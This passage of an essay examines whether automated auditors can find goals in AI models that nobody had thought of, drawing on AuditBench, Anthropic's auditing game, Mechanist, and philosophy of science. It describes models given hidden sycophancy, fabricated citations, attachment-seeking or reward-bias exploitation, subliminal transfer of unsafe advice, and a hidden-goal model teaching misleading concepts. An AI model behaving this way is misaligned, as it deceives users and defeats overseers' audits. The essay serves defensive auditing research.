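To score an investigator, researchers need to know the right answer, so in all these tests they planted the target behaviors themselves, which may make them unrepresentative. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found a quirk much more easily after some kinds of training than after others. Quirks were often hardest to find when the team had worked them into the model's ordinary training, which is probably closer to how an unplanned behavior would arise.

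Artificial targets can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that training had damaged many of the models in *Pando*, which scored only 86% as well as the original model in general conversation. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the models that recovered the most general ability. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's results can also be sensitive to the context it is given.

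A larger problem is that most of AuditBench's targets have habits rather than goals. Flattering the user, inventing citations and growing more cheerful are behaviors, so describing them is a complete answer. Only a few of the 14 look like goals. One target's supposed goal is to make users emotionally attached to it. To test for this goal, an investigator could tell the model that a particular user grows attached only to people who keep their distance. A model with the goal should become cooler toward that user, while a model with a habit of warmth would stay warm. AuditBench's scoring doesn't require such a test, because a guess counts as right if it matches the description of the planted behavior. Anthropic's game came closer to testing for a goal, since the model exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit.

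The investigators in Anthropic's game and in AuditBench did not know the answers, so they had to form hypotheses that were new to them. But somebody had already thought of each answer and usually written it down in the training material.

Automated audits have also found things that nobody planted. Anthropic's agent for wide-ranging conversations found what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of their investigation transcripts for strange behavior they hadn't planted. In a fifth of the transcripts, the target finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message too. The team traced this to an error in their training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. The results they published in March 2026, including a success rate of about 37% for chat alone, predate this correction.

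Both discoveries were odd behaviors that a reader could recognize in a single transcript. A goal might instead produce thousands of transcripts that each look reasonable, as each of the robot's trips to the window does, and the investigator would have to think of the purpose they all serve.

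## Can automation produce a goal hypothesis that nobody had thought of?

AuditBench's agent made ten guesses about each model, and often all ten were wrong. In those cases, ruling out nine guesses would make the tenth look better, but it would still be wrong. Kyle Stanford makes a similar argument about science as a whole in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which Stanford calls eliminative inference. This can lead to the truth only if the true theory is among the candidates.

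### Eliminating the wrong candidates

Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Charles Darwin thought that features of the parents directly produced similar features in their offspring. According to Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford argues that Darwin never considered a common cause, hereditary material that shapes the features of both. Francis Galton, similarly, did not consider that hereditary material might encode an organ without itself developing into it.

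Kyle Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the same pattern in mechanics, from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the present. At each stage, the available evidence also supported a later theory that nobody had yet thought of. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have such rivals too. His argument concerns only serious scientific rivals, so it doesn't depend on far-fetched possibilities such as a demon that deceives everyone.

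One reply is that doubting an explanation requires a specific rival to it. Philip Kitcher wrote in 1993, before Stanford's book, "Give us a rival explanation," and said scientists would then consider whether it was serious. He was discussing theories that no possible evidence could tell apart. Stanford agrees that the bare possibility of a rival is no reason for doubt, but he thinks the historical record is a reason.

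Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied in 2008 that Stanford's cases show the limits of individuals. The scientific community later found the ideas that Darwin and Galton had missed, and quite quickly by historical standards. Stanford answers that the space of serious theories may have no definite boundary, in which case even a large community could search forever without exhausting it.

Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's sample is biased because it consists only of theories that scientists later replaced, all of which had a better rival. Theories with no better rival can't enter the sample, because nobody can yet identify them. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without being able to record that a place has none.

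This seems a good objection to Stanford's claim about science in general, but it is less reassuring about the goals of AI systems. Forber and Godfrey-Smith's argument relies on many scientists working for a long time, whereas an audit may last hours and be carried out by many copies of one language model, which are likely to overlook the same things. But researchers can train as many networks as they like and count how often the goal that best explains a network's behavior was missing from the investigators' first list. They can therefore avoid the bias in Stanford's sample, which scientists cannot do in the same way because they have only one universe to study.

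### What "something else" does to the numbers

Suppose the people investigating the cleaning robot have thought of three goals it might have: reaching the charging dock, reaching the brightest spot and reaching the quietest spot. They give these goals prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and reserve 0.1 for "something else". They then move the dock, close the curtains and leave a loud radio under the window. The robot still goes to its old place under the window.

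The outcome had a probability of only 0.01 under each of the three goals. The robot is really seeking warmth, and under that goal the probability would have been 0.5, because the radiator under the window is on about half the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the outcome under that hypothesis, then divides by the sum of these products, which here is 0.059.

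| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the outcome | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 8.5% |
| Brightest spot | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 5.1% |
| Quietest spot | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.7% |
| Something else | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 84.7% |

If the investigators had left out the last row, they would have ended with the same proportions they started with: 56% for the dock, 33% for the brightest spot and 11% for the quietest. They would seem to have learned nothing from the experiment.

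However, they can't fill in the 0.5 until somebody thinks of warmth. "Something else" covers countless goals, and most of them predict nothing in particular about a place under a window. If "something else" gave the outcome a probability of 0.01, like the other hypotheses, its share would stay at 10%. At 0.001, it would fall to about 1%. The statistician G. A. Barnard, quoted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), thought that adding a "something else" hypothesis was workable as long as one could honestly consider it rather improbable, but in this example it starts out improbable and still ends up mattering most.

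The investigators can notice that all their hypotheses have done badly by comparing the outcome with what each one led them to expect. If a robot seeking the dock would follow it 99 times in 100, and the robot ignores the dock, that hypothesis has predicted badly. A low probability alone is not enough to show this, since any exact sequence of a hundred coin tosses is extremely improbable even if the coin is fair. A program could easily run this check after every experiment, but the check can't produce the hypothesis that the robot seeks warmth.

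Once somebody suggests "warmth", the investigators only have to recalculate the probabilities. They might move 0.02 of the reserved 0.1 to it. The product is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, compared with 0.009 for the other three named goals together, so warmth immediately has 53% of the probability among the four.

### Three ways for a hypothesis to be new

Spelda and Stritecky argue in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* that machine learning can explore possibilities that scientists have left out, which would turn Stanford's problem into an opportunity. Whether it can do this for goals depends on the way in which the missing hypothesis is new.

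A new goal hypothesis may combine familiar pieces in a way nobody had tried. For example, the hypothesis might be that a robot seeks the brightest spot only when its battery is low.

A goal hypothesis that nobody had thought of may be an idea that is familiar from other settings but that people hadn't considered in this one. Warmth is an example, since people already know that animals such as cats seek it.

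The hypothesis may instead need a new concept. The robot might be drawn to some property of rooms that its sensors register but that people have never distinguished. Convincing examples are hard to give because we would need the missing concept to describe them, but a biologist in 1850 would have needed a new concept to propose that a gene was responsible for a trait. The boundary between the two cases is blurred because people often build new concepts out of old ones.

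**Enumeration** is best at finding combinations. By searching more thoroughly than chemists had, MECHEM found reaction pathways they had missed. Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* describes a more surprising case from quantum optics, where Mario Krenn and colleagues had a program search for arrangements of standard laboratory components. They allowed it only two crystals, each of which they thought could produce pairs of photons entangled in three dimensions, so they expected a maximum of 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found an arrangement that gave ten. When the physicists worked out why, they recognized a technique from other areas of optics and developed it into a general concept that they could apply to other experiments.

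So a list of combinations can lead people to a new concept even though the program itself has no new concepts. But the program can use an idea from elsewhere only if somebody has added it to its vocabulary, just as BACON could use only the columns in its table. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A thousand basic concepts form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and every triple would be a goal to test.

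A learned dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder's, can contain a distinction that nobody supplied, which makes it the most promising source of material for new concepts. But a feature isn't yet a hypothesis about a goal. Hu and colleagues stress that a network can represent information without using it, and cite a similar finding about human vision, where many brain areas carry information about an object's category but only some of them predict how people categorize it. A feature for warmth would show that the robot registers warmth, but somebody would still have to propose that the robot seeks it. Unsupervised behavior discovery gets closer to a hypothesis by grouping cases that look alike inside the model, but it does not state what purpose they share.

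A language model can state hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes breadth as the main advantage of such models, since they can combine distant literatures and translate between the vocabularies of different fields. It also warns that a model may present a known idea as new, and that several models trained on similar texts may repeat the same consensus and errors.

A language model could define a new concept in existing words, as people do. It may also use concepts that it doesn't put into words. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI systems develop and use abstract concepts that people can't readily understand. It also cites a proposal that there is an "alien space of science", made up of research directions that scientists overlook because they lack the right tools or intuitions.

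| Method | Untried combination | Idea from elsewhere | New concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Yes, all of them if the space is small enough | Only if somebody adds it to the vocabulary | Not directly, but a surprising result may lead people to one |
| Learned dictionary | Finds features that occur together, but states no hypothesis | Only as a feature that people then recognize | Can isolate a new distinction without naming it |
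| Language model | Yes, but patchily | Yes, this is its main strength | Possible, but hard to recognize |

### How widely do language models search?

The word "patchily" in the table is based mainly on *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models can list every hypothesis that fits some evidence. In one task, a researcher disturbs each part of a system in turn and records which other parts are affected. Suppose disturbing A affects B and C, disturbing B affects C, and disturbing C affects nothing. Then A must act on B and B on C, but A may or may not also act on C directly. Two causal diagrams fit the evidence, and a model should find both.

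With six parts and little evidence, the number of valid diagrams can be much larger. In the largest version of the task, 160 diagrams were valid and each model made 160 proposals. Every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 was valid, but they found only 71%, 72% and 58% of the diagrams, respectively, because they kept repeating earlier proposals.

For comparison, a program that picked valid diagrams at random, with no memory of earlier picks, would find about 63% of them in 160 tries. Two of the models did slightly better and one did worse. But the models' instructions included their earlier proposals, so they could have avoided repeats. A simple enumeration program would have found all 160. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may find more.

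Chen's team also give a reason why asking for more hypotheses may not help. If a model proposes hypothesis *h* with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 0.001, the chance over 160 tries is about 15%, but with *p* = 0 it is zero however many tries there are. On a harder task about genes, tripling the number of proposals changed the share of hypotheses found by −1.4, +1.8 and −9.9 percentage points in the three models tested.

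The models were strongly biased toward simple hypotheses. In one comparison on the genetics task, none of the seven models found any of the valid hypotheses with more than three logical operations. When Chen and colleagues asked for hypotheses of each level of complexity in turn, Grok 4 found 17% of the complex ones and three other models found 3%. Favoring simple hypotheses is often wise, but investigators looking for an unexpected goal should at least decide when to do so. Asking for one level of complexity at a time makes a language model's search more thorough, though still less thorough than enumeration.

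*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) reports a test of 26 language models on research questions from recent papers. The researchers gave the models each paper's puzzle and background but not its hypotheses, and asked the paper's authors to judge the models' proposals. Models without a reasoning stage proposed similar ideas, while reasoning models' ideas varied more. None of the 26 spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that the suspected effect doesn't exist), whereas human scientists did so more freely.

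When investigators look for goals, the null hypothesis is that the system has no goal, only a collection of habits. This was correct for most of AuditBench's models. An agent that never considers the null hypothesis will tend to find a purpose in any collection of odd behaviors. Anthropic's agent did this when it attributed its target's remarks about beekeeping to a coordinated disinformation campaign.

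Models can still produce correct answers that were not in their training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and the correct formulas became known only after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The paper argues that this ability depends on the share of facts that occur only once in the training data. But a chemical formula combines known elements, so these discoveries belong to the first kind.

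### An automated scientist for neural networks

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, automate nearly the whole process, from proposing a hypothesis about a neural network to checking the result. A person supplies a topic, such as improving the safety of language models, along with the criteria for success. Four agents then take turns:

1. The hypothesis agent searches two databases and proposes what to test. One database is a graph of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work, which links each study to the components, tasks and methods it covers. The other contains 43 million papers from 26 fields.
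2. The experiment agent chooses among 32 standard methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, and runs the experiments.
3. The verification agent checks the data and tests whether the conclusions still hold with other methods, datasets or models.
4. The iteration agent sends weak hypotheses or experiments back for revision.

The two databases correspond closely to the first two kinds of novelty. Mechanist uses the graph to find combinations of components, tasks and methods that few people have studied, and the larger database to import ideas from other fields.

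One of Mechanist's reported discoveries extends earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. In the standard example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them comes to prefer owls too. Mechanist tested whether a trait could also pass through data that seems to contradict it. It trained a teacher to give unsafe laboratory advice, collected the teacher's answers to safety questions, and kept only those that GPT-4o judged safe. A student trained on these answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images. The rate was 20.3% for the same model without this training and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

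The increase is large, but its cause is less certain. The teacher's answers were about laboratory safety, so slightly bad advice could have passed the filter and taught the student directly. One answer that passed recommends storing used needles in containers, without mentioning that the containers should be puncture-proof. The main text also lists the same base model for the teacher and the student, while the appendix lists a different one for the teacher. This discrepancy matters because the two share a base model in the standard experiment.

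A second experiment is easier to interpret because checking a picture for bananas is simpler than checking a paragraph for slightly careless advice. Mechanist trained an image generator, the teacher, to prefer bananas, had it draw fruit, and removed every picture of a banana. A student model trained on the remaining pictures drew a banana 25.6% of the time when asked for its favorite fruit, compared with 2.5% for the untrained model and 2.1% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

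Another study shows the second kind of novelty. Suppose someone tells a language model that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model may wrongly say "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. Psychologists already had names for the corresponding human errors, and Mechanist used research on human belief to design its experiments. In the small model Pythia-1B, it found that removing one attention head reduced accuracy on questions about the other person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, and that removing three other heads reduced accuracy on the factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21.

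To measure novelty, Wang and Fang's team had Mechanist, Claude Code and an earlier system called AI Scientist each propose ten hypotheses on each of four broad topics. All three ran on Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 rated the hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability, and gave Mechanist's the highest ratings. These ratings are reasonable evidence that the databases help, but weak evidence that nobody had thought of the hypotheses before, because GPT-5.6 may lack information about some relevant papers and may rate an old idea as novel when it is worded differently.

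The team also measured how varied the hypotheses were. They turned each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated their average distance from the center of the set. Removing the graph of 13,000 studies made the set less varied. But a set of well-known ideas from distant fields would also score highly, so this measure doesn't show whether any hypothesis was new.

None of Mechanist's case studies is about a goal that nobody intended. The closest is the preference for bananas, but Mechanist itself had put that preference into the teacher.

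### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Investigators who can't think of the right goal can look instead for what training has changed. If they run the same text through a model before and after further training, they can subtract one set of activations from the other:

*d* = *a*(after) − *a*(before).

Subtracting a model's activations before new training from its activations afterward removes what the two versions share, so the difference points toward what the training added. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Julian Minder and others in which an agent that compared activations this way inferred the subject of the new training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

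In 2025, OpenAI researchers applied this kind of comparison to sparse autoencoder features to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. The comparison turned up what they called persona features, which help control the wider misbehavior. This is the best example here of an automated method pointing investigators to an explanation they hadn't specified in advance. The explanation still belongs to the second kind of novelty, because playing a character is a familiar idea.

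An activation oracle also produces the words. It is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In AuditBench, the researchers collected activations from 50 general prompts and questioned the oracle five times about each token. The oracle was among the tools that usually exposed the target model opposed to AI regulation, at least in that model's easiest version. Across the easiest group of models, it improved on chat alone for eight of the 14 behaviors.

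It isn't clear how much of this requires looking inside the model. In 2026, three of AuditBench's creators and other colleagues reported that simple baselines using a language model are competitive with more elaborate methods for comparing models.

Comparison also needs a suitable earlier version of the model. If a company adds a small amount of training to a finished model, the difference is small and easy to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their targets easier to investigate than models in which a behavior emerged more diffusely. A goal that formed during the original training has no clear starting point. Investigators could compare versions saved during training, as Mechanist did to see when its belief heads appeared, but between any two versions the model also learns thousands of other things.

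### Is it harder to think of the goal or to test it?

AuditBench and HYVE seem to disagree about whether generating or testing hypotheses is harder. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues say that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to generate the right one. But most of HYVE's failures came when it tested its hypotheses.

HYVE's agent had a much smaller space to search than AuditBench's. A component in one of HYVE's small networks can do only a limited number of things, so a sensible first guess was often close. AuditBench's agent had to consider anything a chatbot might do, with any user and on any subject.

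AuditBench's agent and HYVE also tested their hypotheses in different ways. Once the agent suspected that a model treated Anthropic's staff differently, the agent could claim to work at Anthropic and see how the model responded. HYVE had to write code that changed the right numbers inside a network, and design the change so that a false hypothesis would fail the test.

Whether better hypotheses or better testing would help more depends on which is weaker. The chance of success is roughly *g* × *v*, where *g* is the chance that the right hypothesis gets onto the list and *v* is the chance that testing then picks it out. If *g* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.5, raising *v* to 0.9 takes the chance of success from 45% to 81%. If *g* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.9, the same gain has to come from better hypotheses.

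Mechanist provides some evidence about how well agents test hypotheses supplied by others. Its developers gave it the main claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers, and it had to design and run experiments to check them. Human experts scored its execution at 92% and its experimental design at 83%, the lowest of their four scores. So agents in 2026 can often test a claim they are given, but designing the right experiment is still the weakest part, as it was for HYVE.

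Both steps are hard for goals. The space of possible goals is at least as open-ended as AuditBench's, and a test has to distinguish a goal from a habit, which AuditBench's scoring did not require.

### Finding a feature without a name

Even if a machine isolates what the robot is seeking, somebody still has to describe it, and both people and language models tend to describe a new thing with the nearest familiar word. Imagine a feature that is active in 100 rooms with a warm spot. In 90 of them the warmth comes from sunlight, so a labeling model calls the feature "sunlight". The label would get a good score, but an investigator who trusted it would never look at the radiator. The ten rooms where the label fails contain the information needed to correct it.

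*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) presents this as a general challenge, since people will need to put machine discoveries into a vocabulary they can recognize and value. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti goes further, arguing that machine learning can't change the concepts of biology, because even if an algorithm sorts data into new classes by itself, people have to interpret those classes with concepts they already have.

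Champion replies that people can start from old concepts and still revise them, and describes a study that handled this problem with some care. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a network to predict, partly from photographs, which defendants a judge would detain before trial. The data covered more than 50,000 arrests in one North Carolina county. The network had picked up something in the faces that wasn't on any list of known factors. To find out what it was, the researchers generated pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible but for which the network predicted very different chances of detention.

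They showed the pairs to non-experts, who said that the defendants likely to be released looked "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced". A second group rated real photographs for these two qualities, and the ratings confirmed the link to the network's predictions. The researchers avoided experts because they wanted to know what the network had found, not what an expert could read into it.

The two phrases are ordinary English, so this became the first or second kind of novelty once people had named it. The network may have found a single property with no name, to which grooming and a heavy face are the closest familiar things. Investigators can test for this by measuring how much of a feature's behavior the label accounts for. If the label leaves much of it unexplained, the feature may need a new concept. In another of Champion's cases, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur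 much better than existing theory did. Geophysicists then found that three known physical quantities accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions, which left little to name.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models could teach people the missing concepts. In conversation, the model would keep track of what the user already understands and choose its explanations accordingly, as a good tutor would. It could help to add a new word to the model's vocabulary for a concept that differs slightly from the human one. For example, with a word for what the model considers a good answer, people could ask about that concept without reducing it to "good". They also cite earlier work in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. That result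 suggests people aren't permanently limited to concepts they already have words for.

This approach requires the model to cooperate. A model that is hiding a goal has a reason to teach a misleading concept, and a student who doesn't know the true concept would struggle to notice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend inspecting a model's internals when looking for deception or hidden goals. They also suggest combining the two methods by changing parts of the model during the conversation and asking it to explain the effects, since a deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers can see.

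Whether or not the model cooperates, the best way to check that a new word means something is to test whether a person who has learned it can predict the model's choices in situations the lessons didn't cover. The person's feeling that they understand the word is not enough to show this.

### An experiment that could settle it

AuditBench and Anthropic's auditing game can't show that an investigator has found a goal nobody had thought of, because someone had to think of each goal in order to plant it. The following experiment could show this.

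1. Train many agents in simulated worlds where a computer has generated hundreds of properties at random. In training, the properties that could serve as goals always occur together, as the dock, the light and the warmth do. Nobody chooses which one an agent learns to seek, and nobody knows.
2. Before the investigation, ask many people from different fields to list every goal they can think of for each agent. Ask several language models for thousands more, including the one that will run the investigation, but give them no tools. Seal the lists.
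3. Let the automated investigator study the agents. It must submit each hypothesis as a program that predicts what an agent will do in any given world, so that its success doesn't depend on finding a good name.
4. Test the hypothesis in new worlds where its predictions differ from those of every goal on the sealed lists.
5. Change the internal feature that supposedly represents the goal, and check whether the agent heads where the hypothesis predicts, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese.
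6. Repeat the investigation with experimental results secretly taken from a different agent, and check that the answer changes to match.

Suppose the best goal on the lists predicts 55% of an agent's choices in the new worlds, while the investigator's hypothesis predicts 90%. This would be good evidence that the investigator had found something the people and the other models had missed. The lists also show whether an investigation discovered a successful hypothesis or only selected it from the thousands that the language model had already produced without tools.

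Researchers could then work out how the hypothesis was new. If some combination of the listed goals predicts the agent's choices equally well, the hypothesis was an untried combination. If an expert from another field recognizes it immediately, the panel missed an idea that already existed in that field. If neither is true, and people can predict the agent's choices only after learning a new term for what it seeks, the investigator has found a goal that needed a new concept.

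The result would always depend on which people and models wrote the lists, and a larger panel might have thought of the goal. The random worlds would also have to contain properties that people don't already have words for, which is difficult to arrange because people write the program that generates them. A second network could generate the worlds instead, so that some of their regularities come from its training and not from anyone's list. Even if the experiment failed, the share of agents whose goals were missing from every list would directly measure how often Stanford's problem arises.
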